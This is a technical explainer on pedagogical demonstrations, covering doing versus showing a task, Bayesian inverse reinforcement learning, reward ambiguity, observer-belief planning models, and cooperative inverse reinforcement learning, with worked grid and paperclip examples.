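# Showing a task versus doing it: demonstrations chosen to teach a goal or reward function

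## The difference between doing a task and showing it

Teaching by demonstration means performing a task in front of a learner to convey its goal. A demonstrator, human or machine, can simply do the task, or can choose each action to help the learner understand it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a cook preparing raw chicken. A cook who only wants dinner uses the most efficient method that keeps raw meat off the other food. If a novice is watching, she may also make sure he sees her scrub her hands after touching the meat. From this he can infer that raw chicken should not touch the other ingredients, and perhaps that it is dangerous.

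Doing a task means acting only to accomplish it, without regard to anyone watching. Showing a task means acting so that an observer learns the goal or the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or step and so defines what the agent is trying to achieve. Showing usually accomplishes the task too. For example, someone who shows a novice how to cook a chicken still ends up with a cooked chicken. A demonstration produced by showing is called a pedagogical demonstration.

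The research draws on the psychology of teaching and on learning from demonstration. The psychology of teaching studies how a helpful teacher picks examples and how learners interpret an example they know someone picked for them. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with the concept "even numbers". A random draw is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a learner who sees only twos will probably conclude that the concept is the number 2. Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which programs acquire a skill or a goal by observing an expert. Ho and colleagues combined the two fields by treating a whole course of action as an example that a teacher selects.

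### A task in mathematical form

Both lines of work usually describe a task formally as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A grid of four cells can illustrate every part. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the goal is at the top right. The top-left tile is white and the bottom-right tile is orange. The agent can move only up or right, and every move succeeds. Entering the goal earns 10 points and ends the task. The white tile is worth 0 points. The orange tile is either safe, and worth 0 points, or dangerous, and the agent loses 2 points by entering it.

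A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one demonstration. This grid allows two, one across the white tile and one across the orange tile. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. "Always go up first" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the start". The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. With a discount factor of 0.9, going up at the start has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right has the same value if orange is safe, but −2 + 9 = 7 if orange is dangerous.

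The penalty in this example depends on the tile's color, not its location. Color is a feature of the state, and a feature-based reward function computes the reward from such features, so the same function applies to any other grid with orange tiles. With three colors, each either safe or dangerous, there are eight possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues used this set in their experiments with colored tiles.

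Real demonstrators do not always take the best action. Modelers allow for this with a soft-maximizing policy, also known as a Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in the state. λ is the temperature, which sets how often the agent departs from its best action. If orange is dangerous and λ is 1, the agent goes up with probability 0.88 and steps onto the orange tile with probability 0.12. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and at temperatures near zero the agent almost never steps onto orange. If orange is safe, the two actions have equal value, so the agent takes each half the time at any temperature.

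Ho and colleagues call λ an "inverse temperature", but they divide by it, as above, so it behaves as a temperature. They note that the agent always takes the best action as λ approaches zero and acts at random as λ grows. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) multiply by a parameter β, which is an inverse temperature. Anyone comparing values across papers has to check whether the formula divides or multiplies by the parameter.

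### From actions back to rewards

Planning starts from a reward function and arrives at actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way and infers the reward function that explains observed behavior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a problem of weighing evidence. The observer begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. For each candidate he works out how probable the observed actions would be if the expert were following a Boltzmann policy for it. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

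P(R | trajectory) = P(trajectory | R) P(R) / Σ P(trajectory | R′) P(R′)

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. In the four-cell grid, only the first move involves a choice, so the trajectory's probability is just the probability of that move. The table assumes a temperature of 1 and an observer who initially considers orange equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

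| Route the observer sees | Probability if orange is safe | Probability if orange is dangerous | Observer's belief that orange is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across white | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Across orange | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Suppose orange is safe and the demonstrator knows it. If she is only doing the task, she has no reason to prefer either route, so she crosses the white tile half the time. When she does, she collects her 10 points, but the observer's belief that orange is safe drops from 50 to 36 percent. If she is showing the task, she crosses the orange tile, which earns her the same 10 points and raises his belief to 81 percent.

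The calculation in the table relies on two assumptions that Ramachandran and Amir state about the expert. The first is that she is trying to maximize her total reward, so she is not exploring, for example. The second is that her policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what has already happened. More generally, Ho and colleagues point out that IRL researchers typically assume experts are only doing the task. A demonstrator who is showing the task may violate both of Ramachandran and Amir's assumptions. She may give up reward to inform the observer, and once he has seen her cross an orange tile, she has less reason to cross another, so her next action depends on what he already knows. Such a mismatch between how a learner assumes demonstrations arise and how they actually arise is called misspecification.

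Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, distinguish two kinds of observer. A literal observer assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task; the table shows this observer's beliefs. A pragmatic observer assumes that she is choosing her actions to inform. The terms come from the study of language. If a friend says she ate "some of the pizza", she has not literally ruled out having eaten all of it, but a listener concludes that some is left because she would otherwise have said "all".

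The same reasoning applies to the grid. A demonstrator who always takes the route that brings a literal observer closest to the truth crosses orange when it is safe and white when orange is dangerous. A pragmatic observer who knows this can tell with certainty from a single demonstration which case holds. But if the demonstrator was only doing the task and happened to take the white route past a safe orange tile, the pragmatic observer becomes certain of something false, while the literal observer only leans the wrong way. The literal observer can benefit from teaching without knowing that he is being taught, because the demonstrator has already taken his way of reasoning into account.

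### Why many reward functions fit the same behavior

A larger difficulty for IRL is that behavior rarely singles out one reward function, because a large set of them makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The set is the policy's behavioral equivalence class. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

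Several sensible reward functions can explain the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small Markov decision process in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice. They therefore keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one.

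Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward function. Skalse and colleagues state that no number of expert demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same expert behavior.

Potential shaping is one way to construct such a pair. It assigns a number Φ to every state, with zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. If the white tile has a potential of 5 and every other tile has a potential of zero, entering the white tile earns 4.5 points, and moving from there to the goal earns 5 instead of 10. The value of going up at the start is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so the agent behaves exactly as before.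 An observer cannot tell whether the agent is rewarded for entering white tiles or only for reaching the goal.

The scale of the rewards is similarly hard to infer. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behavior of an agent that always acts optimally. For a Boltzmann agent, doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every action probability the same, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't recover the scale.

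Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless when all the compatible reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. A learner who only needs an optimal policy for the four-cell grid can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies there as the true one. The ambiguity can matter when the grid changes. Suppose an optimal demonstrator avoids the orange tile, and the learner cannot tell whether stepping on orange loses 1 point or 2. In a new grid, the direct route crosses an orange tile and takes two moves, while the detour around it takes four. The detour has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. The direct route has a value of 8 if orange loses 1 point and 7 if it loses 2, so the better route depends on which reward function is correct.

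Much of the work on this problem has tried to improve how the learner chooses among candidate reward functions. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that prefer the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from inferior ones. Ramachandran and Amir put background knowledge into the prior, for instance that most states in a planning problem have low rewards and a few have high ones. In showing, the demonstrator instead gives the learner better evidence.

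Showing cannot remove all of the ambiguity. By Bayes' rule, if two reward functions give every trajectory the same probability when the demonstrator is just doing the task, no trajectory changes a literal observer's relative confidence in them. But a demonstrator can quickly reveal a difference that ordinary performance would reveal only slowly or by luck, as with the safe orange tile.

### When the observer has to generalize

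All of this effort is wasted if the observer will only ever face the identical task, because he can copy an efficient performance move for move. In the four-cell grid, someone who has seen the white route can repeat it forever, collecting 10 points each time, without ever finding out about orange. Ho, Cushman and colleagues design their experiments to include information that generalizes beyond the immediate activity, since doing and showing differ only where such information exists. If there is none, the demonstrator's best strategy is to do the activity and let the learner copy it. They connect this point to a claim by the developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely that communicative demonstrations serve to pass on generalizable knowledge.

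Copying someone's moves works only if the learner starts in the same state, can perform the same actions and gets the same results from them. Few everyday lessons meet these conditions. An adult who teaches a child to tie her shoes slows down, exaggerates, and pauses at or repeats certain key actions, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues take these changes as clues to which parts of the sequence are essential and which are incidental. The child needs to know the difference when she ties a different pair of shoes. Ramachandran and Amir make a similar case for learning the expert's reward function instead of imitating the policy directly, since a learner who knows the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

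### Legible motion

Showing resembles legible motion, an idea from robotics, but serves a different need. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer would expect given the goal, from legible motion, which reveals the goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". In its example, a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one nearby. A direct reach is predictable, but for a while it could be heading for either object. A reach that bends away from the red object is less expected but makes the target clear sooner. As in showing, the robot plans around an observer's inference. However, the observer of legible motion wants to know the goal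 of the present movement before it ends, perhaps so that he can keep out of the way or pick up something else. Legible motion saves him time, even if he never has to reach for anything himself, because he would otherwise have to wait until the hand closed on the object. The observer of a pedagogical demonstration can wait until the end, because he needs the reward function for tasks he will face later.

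## Models of a demonstrator who plans for an observer's beliefs

A model of showing needs a rule for choosing the demonstration that will teach the observer the most. Psychologists first worked out such a rule for simpler lessons, in which the teacher picks examples of a concept instead of performing a task. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows the concept and a learner who has several hypotheses about it. Later models of demonstration used their rule for the teacher almost unchanged.

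### Teaching by example

The teacher is more likely to choose data d if they would give the learner a stronger belief in the correct hypothesis h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values still need scaling to add up to 1. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most convincing data. When α is close to 0, she picks almost at random among all the data that fit the concept. When α is 1, she picks data in proportion to the belief they would produce. When α is very large, she almost always picks the best data. Shafto and colleagues let her choose data that aren't the best because she may be wrong about how the learner thinks. They set α to 1 in all their results.

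The even-numbers example illustrates the rule. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 1,000 and the learner starts with three equally likely concepts: the number 2, the even numbers, and all whole numbers. He assumes each example is a random draw from the concept, with repeats allowed. If the concept is the even numbers, the draws 2, 2, 2 and the draws 2, 18, 202 each have a probability of (1/500)³, or 8 in a billion. But if the concept is the number 2, the draws 2, 2, 2 are certain, so after seeing them, the probability the learner gives to the even numbers falls to about 8 in a billion.

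The draws 2, 18, 202 rule out "the number 2". They also count against "all whole numbers", which would produce them with probability 1 in a billion. The learner's belief in "even numbers" rises to 8/9. A teacher with an α of 1 is therefore about 110 million times as likely to choose 2, 18, 202 as 2, 2, 2.

A learner who knows that someone is teaching him can do better than treat the examples as random draws. He can use the teacher's rule as his account of where the data came from:

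P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

The teacher's choice depends on the learner's inference, which in turn depends on the teacher's choice. Shafto and colleagues solve the equations for the choice and the inference by starting from random draws and applying each equation in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

They illustrate this with a small "line game". The line has three cells, and the concept is an unbroken stretch of one, two or three of them, which makes six possible concepts. The teacher picks two cells and labels each one as inside or outside the stretch. If the stretch covers the whole line, labeling the left and middle cells, or the middle and right cells, leaves a learner who expects random examples with a belief of 0.5 in the correct stretch, because the third cell might be outside it. Labeling the two ends raises his belief to 1. With an α of 1, the teacher picks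 the two ends with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5, compared with one third if she chose at random.

Further rounds can change what a pair of labels means. Suppose the teacher labels the left cell as inside and the right cell as outside. The stretch could be the left cell alone or the left and middle cells together, and a learner who expects random examples gives each a probability of 0.5. But a teacher whose stretch is the left cell alone has two other pairs that would identify it, so she uses the ambiguous pair only 20 percent of the time. A teacher whose stretch is two cells long has no pair that would identify it, and she uses each of her three pairs a third of the time. A learner who considers which labels the teacher could have given but didn't gives the two-cell stretch a probability of 0.33/(0.33 + 0.20), or about 0.63, and further rounds push the figure toward 1.

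### Treating a trajectory as an example

In 2016, Ho and colleagues applied the teacher's rule to trajectories in three steps. The first two are the same as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The first step computes P_doing(j | R), the probability of a trajectory j when a demonstrator with reward function R is only doing the task. The second computes P_observing(R | j), the probability that a literal observer assigns to R by Bayes' rule after seeing j.

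The final step raises this belief to the power α and divides by the total over all the trajectories she could choose:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

This demonstrator plans for a literal observer, and the calculation stops there. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the calculation continues until teacher and learner have fully taken each other into account.

Ho and colleagues analyze a grid three cells wide and two cells high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the possible goals are X at the top left and Y at the top right. Four routes reach a goal in two moves. They call a route "out" if it goes around the outside of the grid and "in" if it passes between the goals. Their proof needs only inequalities, so the table's probabilities for doing the task are illustrative. The other columns follow from these probabilities if the observer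 initially considers both goals equally likely.

| Route | Doing, if the goal is X | Doing, if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up (x_out) | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Up, then left (x_in) | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Up, then right (y_in) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| Right, then up (y_out) | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

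Someone who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route to X. But a person heading for Y would be more likely to take one of them by mistake. Going up first is a sensible way to start toward Y, so she could end up at X through one mistake on the second move, whereas going left first would already be a mistake. The outer route, which starts left, is therefore better evidence for X, and a demonstrator who is showing the task prefers it.

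This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If X is the goal, let the outer route to X have probability a and the inner route probability b. If Y is the goal, let the inner route have probability c and the outer route probability d. Under a Boltzmann policy, a is at least as large as b, and c is larger than d, so ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), and hence a/(a + d) > b/(b + c). The two sides are the observer's belief in X after the outer route and after the inner route, respectively. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, people asked to show a goal also favored routes of this kind.

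### Loops, and the missing cost of acting

The 2016 model also predicts that a demonstrator will sometimes move in loops. Suppose one move is four times as probable under the true goal as under the only other possible goal. After making it, she can step back and make it again. The step back is equally improbable under both goals, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the observer's belief. If his belief in the true goal starts at 0.50, it rises to 0.80 after one such move, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. With an α of 10, the demonstrator is about eight times as likely to make the move three times as to make it once.

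Ho and colleagues predict loops where the penalty for a longer trajectory is negligible. But their showing formula has no term for that penalty, and four passes would be even more convincing. The loop ends because they cap trajectory length, at four steps for their grid with three possible goals. They also kept only trajectories whose probability under doing was higher than one in a million for at least one possible goal.

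The cap is necessary because the model has to list every trajectory before it can assign probabilities to them. With four directions, there are up to 4.2 million sequences of 11 moves and about a quadrillion sequences of 25. When Ho and colleagues fitted the model to people's behavior on colored tiles, they used caps of 7 to 11 steps, but some participants took more than 25. To include these participants, they averaged over the listed trajectories to get one set of action probabilities for each tile. Because these probabilities depend only on the current tile, they can't describe someone who crosses the border between two safe colors twice to make a point and then heads for the goal.

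Because the model omits costs, it can predict poor demonstrations even without loops. Suppose orange is dangerous in the four-cell grid. At a temperature of 1, someone who is only doing the task steps onto it with probability 0.12. The observer's belief that orange is dangerous would be 0.64 after the white route and 0.19 after the orange one. With an α of 1, the showing formula gives the orange route a probability of 0.19/(0.64 + 0.19) = 0.23. The demonstrator takes the penalty about twice as often as someone who is only doing the task, and misleads the observer when she does.

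Raising α to 10 nearly eliminates this mistake because the white route is more informative and also earns more total reward. Raising α doesn't help when the more informative route earns less. If a detour reduces total reward by the same amount under every reward function the observer considers, it becomes less probable under all of them, and most of the effect cancels when the observer compares them. The model therefore treats a detour that loses little reward almost the same as one that loses a lot.

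### Making the observer's belief part of the task

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the list of trajectories with a planning problem that they call an observer belief MDP. A state in this MDP has two parts: the demonstrator's position in the world and the literal observer's current beliefs about the task. The available actions are the same as before. Each one changes the world in the usual way, and it also changes the observer's beliefs by Bayes' rule. The reward for a step is

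R(s, a, s′) + κ [b′(true task) − b(true task)]

Here b is the observer's belief before the step and b′ is his belief after it. κ (kappa) is the weight she gives to informing him. If κ is 10, moving him from complete disbelief to certainty is worth 10 points. Ho and colleagues use the same reward in *Communication in Action*, but write β for κ. They call this kind of planning "belief-directed" and planning that aims only at effects on the world "instrumental".

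In the four-cell grid with a safe orange tile, both routes earn the same points. The orange route leaves the observer's belief that orange is safe at 0.81, and the white route leaves it at 0.36. With a κ of 10, this difference gives the orange route an advantage of about 4.5 points. At a temperature of 1, the demonstrator crosses orange with probability 0.99. She would still prefer the orange route if it required a detour that lost her less than 4.5 points. When orange is dangerous, crossing it incurs the penalty and misleads the observer, so she takes that route less than 1 percent of the time.

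Without discounting, the rewards for changing the observer's belief have a simple total. If his belief in the true task goes from b₀ through b₁ and b₂ to b_T, the changes add up to

κ [(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (b_T − b_{T−1})] = κ (b_T − b₀)

Every intermediate belief appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the first and last beliefs remain. A loop that raises the observer's belief and then lowers it back earns nothing. A loop that makes him more confident earns points, but fewer each time. In the looping example above, with a κ of 10, the first pass earns 3.0 points, the second 1.4 and the third 0.4. If each pass loses her 1 point in wasted moves, the demonstrator makes two and then heads for the goal. Because her action depends on what the observer already believes, she can leave a tile in one direction on her first visit and in another on her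 third, which a policy based only on her position can't do.

In the observer belief MDP, the demonstrator keeps the reward for the belief she has built up in the observer, which gives her a reason to change her behavior. The belief term resembles potential shaping, but potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged because it cancels any gain by the time the task ends.

Discounting changes the sum slightly, because a gain in belief counts for more when it comes early. With a discount factor of 0.95, a rise of 0.4 followed one step later by a fall of 0.4 adds (0.4 − 0.38)κ = 0.02κ instead of zero, so the demonstrator has a reason to put the informative part of the lesson first.

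The reward depends on the observer's belief in the complete task, which affects how much each part of a lesson is worth. If three colors may each be safe or dangerous, the observer starts with a belief of 1/8 in the correct combination. Teaching him one color with certainty raises this to 1/4, a second raises it to 1/2, and the third raises it to 1. With κ = 10, the three colors are worth 1.25, 2.5 and 5 points. A demonstrator who leaves out the last color gives up more than half of what she could have earned by teaching, even though an observer who knows two of the three colors could already plan well in many new grids.

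How often a demonstrator repeats an action depends on how careful she thinks the observer expects people to be. If he assumes that someone doing the task has a temperature of 0.08, a single crossing of an orange tile convinces him that orange is safe, because such a person would almost never step onto a dangerous tile. If he assumes a temperature of 3, one crossing raises his belief that orange is safe from 0.50 to only 0.60, and a second raises it to 0.69, so repeating the crossing is worthwhile. In their 2018 simulations, Ho and colleagues gave the agent that was only doing the task a temperature of 0.08, but had the showing demonstrator assume that her observer expected a temperature of 3. The simulated repetitions are weak evidence for the model, because these values were chosen partly to produce trajectories that looked like people's.

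Ordinary doing is a special case of the new model. It occurs when κ is zero, so the demonstrator doesn't care about the observer's beliefs, or when she assumes that he expects completely random behavior, so her actions can't inform him. Researchers can therefore test statistically whether the extra parameters are needed to explain a person's actions. Ho and colleagues found that they were usually needed when people were showing but usually not when people were doing.

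### Actions that may fail

The observer belief MDP can also handle actions with uncertain results, which the 2016 model did not include. Ho and colleagues give the example of a poor-quality can opener that fails on some cans. A person can convey how it should work by exaggerating the right motions, even if the can stays shut.

Their grid version uses green "jumper" tiles, which sometimes carry the agent two tiles forward instead of one. A strong jumper does this three times out of four, and a weak one once in four. The agent loses 10 points for landing on a red tile. The demonstrator knows whether her jumper is strong or weak, but the observer doesn't. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a demonstrator would try to jump over a red tile with probability 0.60 if her jumper is strong and 0.05 if it is weak. The observer starts out undecided and sees her try the jump and land on red.

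An observer who looks only at the outcome lowers his belief that the jumper is strong to 0.25, because failure is three times as likely with a weak one. A literal observer also considers her choice to try. A failed attempt has a probability of 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 with a strong jumper and 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 with a weak one, so his belief that the jumper is strong, which is true, rises to 0.80.

Taking such a risk to teach makes sense only if the observer thinks about the demonstrator's purposes. Ho and colleagues simulated one demonstrator who planned for a literal observer and another who planned for an observer who learned only from outcomes. Both jumped more often than an agent only doing the task, but only the first took more risky jumps. Researchers can use this difference to test whether people who teach by demonstration rely on an observer's ability to infer their purposes.

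### Observers who know or suspect that they are being taught

A pragmatic observer uses Bayes' rule too, but he replaces the probability of each action under doing with its probability under showing:

new belief in a task ∝ P_showing(a | s, b, task) × P(s′ | s, a, task) × old belief in the task

The b in this formula is the belief of an imaginary literal observer. The demonstrator plans for that observer, so the pragmatic observer has to track what the literal observer would believe as well as his own belief.

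Ho and colleagues also describe an observer who is unsure whether the demonstrator is trying to inform him. This observer considers every combination of a task and a type of demonstrator, and updates his beliefs about both at once. The table compares three observers in the four-cell grid. All three start out believing that orange is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the unsure observer also believes that the demonstrator is equally likely to be showing the task or just doing it. The temperature is 1 and κ is 10.

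| Observer | Belief that orange is safe after the white route | Belief that orange is safe after the orange route |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unsure | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Pragmatic | 0.01 | over 0.99 |

The unsure observer also updates his belief that the demonstrator is showing, which rises from 0.50 to 0.62 if she crosses orange and falls to 0.42 if she crosses white. If she was only doing the task and happened to cross white beside a safe orange tile, he is misled less than the pragmatic observer. The same uncertainty means he learns somewhat less when she is showing.

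Ho and colleagues describe two effects that help pragmatic observers. First, these observers draw stronger conclusions from evidence that would already have persuaded a literal observer, because they infer that the demonstrator wanted them to reach those conclusions. Second, they can explain actions that a literal observer would attribute to error. If someone tidying a table puts a block down on some paperclips and the clips stick to it, the detour doesn't help with the tidying. A literal observer treats it as a slip, although he still learns something from the clips. A pragmatic observer infers that she wanted him to know the block is magnetic. If no clips had stuck, he would have had little evidence to strengthen.

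A demonstrator could also plan for a pragmatic observer, who could in turn take that planning into account, and so on. Ho and colleagues treat these steps as levels in a cognitive hierarchy, an idea from behavioral economics, and note that a few levels are usually enough for such models to predict behavior well. In the four-cell grid, another level would make little difference. A demonstrator who plans for a literal observer avoids a safe orange tile about 1 percent of the time, and one who plans for a pragmatic observer avoids it less than 0.01 percent of the time. In the line game, though, the later rounds changed the meaning of an ambiguous pair of labels. Whether two or three levels are enough depends on how much ambiguity remains after the first ones.

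Higher levels can also describe behavior that the basic model can't. If the observer is unsure whether the demonstrator is teaching, she might first want to convince him that she is, perhaps by catching his eye or doing something conspicuously odd. The same planning method can also model concealment, since a demonstrator who is rewarded for lowering the observer's belief in the true task will hide what she is doing.

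All these models assume that the demonstrator knows the observer's starting beliefs and how he updates them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in real life, and they leave demonstrators who are uncertain about the observer to future work. The models also assume that the observer only watches. If he could act or ask questions, the two would be playing a cooperative game.

### The comparison with language

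The hierarchy has the same structure as the Rational Speech Act model, which linguists and psychologists use to explain how people understand more than the literal meaning of a sentence. The same equations apply to the remark about eating "some of the pizza". Suppose the speaker can say only "some" or "all", and is equally likely to have eaten part of the pizza or all of it. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it assigns each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only if she ate everything. With an α of 1, a speaker who ate everything says "all" with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. A speaker who left some pizza always says "some". A listener who knows this and hears "some" therefore assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 to there being pizza left.

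The same equations therefore cover words, examples and trajectories. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank argue that such inferences rest on assumptions about people who choose among alternatives to inform each other. They argue that these inferences apply, in principle, to gestures and other actions as well as to speech.

The difference is in where the literal meaning comes from. English speakers share a convention for what "some" means, but there is no such convention for crossing an orange tile. Ho and colleagues instead derive its meaning from what a person who was only doing the task would be likely to do. They give the example of a cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars while a friend is watching. Her friend understands that she can balance without her hands, even though the action isn't part of any code, because he knows what normally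 happens to a cyclist who can't.

Without such a starting point, the equations allow arbitrary codes. A demonstrator and an observer could agree that crossing white means orange is safe and crossing orange means orange is dangerous. If both kept to this, he would always reach the right conclusion, and her choices would be the most informative available given how he interpreted them. Shafto and colleagues note that their equations generally have several solutions, and that specifying how the teacher initially selects data is enough to pick one out. The models of Ho and colleagues start from a demonstrator who is just doing the task, which is why an observer can learn from a demonstrator he has never met.

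Actions also differ from words in having practical effects of their own, and the ordinary reward in the observer belief MDP accounts for these.

### Whether people could compute this

An obvious objection is that these calculations are too hard for anyone to do while demonstrating an everyday task. Planning is already demanding when only the physical world changes, and a belief-directed demonstrator must also plan over everything the observer might come to believe. With eight possible reward functions and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 19,448 possible belief states for every position in the grid. A pragmatic observer faces an even harder calculation, because he has to solve the demonstrator's planning problem for each of the eight reward functions before he can interpret a single action.

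Ho and colleagues needed approximations even on a computer. They first explored which beliefs an observer was likely to reach and kept only those. After each action, they moved the observer's belief to the nearest one they had kept, and then solved this simplified problem exactly. They also point out that the standard methods of planning for an agent who is uncertain about the state of the world rely on a mathematical property that the observer belief MDP lacks, so those methods don't automatically carry over.

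They answer the objection by saying that they describe the problem people solve when they teach and learn, and what a good solution looks like, without claiming to know the mental steps. The vision scientist David Marr called this a computational-level account. Shafto and colleagues take the same position. They accept that doing the recursion in one's head would be extremely demanding, but say that people may reach the same result without explicit recursion.

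Shafto and colleagues also have some evidence about how people might do so. In two experiments, some participants chose examples for others before learning from examples themselves. In one experiment, these participants showed all three of the effects the model predicted for learners, while those who only learned showed two. In the other, they showed all four predicted effects, while those who only learned again showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples suit which concepts, and can later recall the answer instead of working it out. If so, pragmatic observers should do best in tasks they have previously taught to others.

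The computational-level reply is reasonable, but it limits what a good fit between the model and people's behavior can show. On a grid of colored tiles, a person who follows the rule "touch every safe color on the way to the goal" would behave much like a belief-directed planner. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to include situations where the simple rule and the full calculation lead to different actions, as the risky jumps do for a demonstrator who ignores the observer's ability to infer purposes. Ho and colleagues propose looking for shortcuts among those already known from ordinary planning, such as grouping actions into larger units and ignoring irrelevant details. They leave open whether people use the same mental processes to plan for an observer's beliefs as for the physical world.

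## Teaching as a game in which person and machine share a reward

In the observer belief MDP, the demonstrator cares about informing the observer because the modelers give her a weight, κ, for doing so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives her a practical reason instead, because the observer is a robot that will work for her and she gains when it has a better idea of what she wants.

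"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" aims to make robots serve people's actual goals, and it identifies two problems with having a robot watch people and apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is rewarding and try to get some for itself. The paper fixes this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the person's reward. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A helpful teacher would also show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

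### The rules of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is an MDP with two players, a person and a robot, in which the next state depends on what both of them do. The reward for each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the person wants, such as the recipe she has in mind. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot starts out knowing only how probable each value is. At every step both players see the state and each other's actions, and both earn the same reward. The robot's choices can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards, because they could reveal θ.

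A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. The reward includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so the players do these things only when they lead to more reward later.

In the apprenticeship version, the game has a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Someone who is only doing the task takes whichever action earns her the most on her own turn, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert". The robot's best response to this behavior is to apply IRL to her actions and then maximize the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probabilities IRL assigns them. But if the robot uses IRL, she may do better by acting differently.

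### Paperclips and staples

Their example is a game about making office supplies in which each player moves once. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

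If she is only doing the task, she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that sees two staples therefore concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips together are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

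Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| Her move | Reward from her move | Robot's reply | Reward from the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she were alone, her best move would be to make two staples. By making one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. The three moves lead to totals of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ, so one of each is the best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's best replies stay the same once it knows that she chooses this way, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

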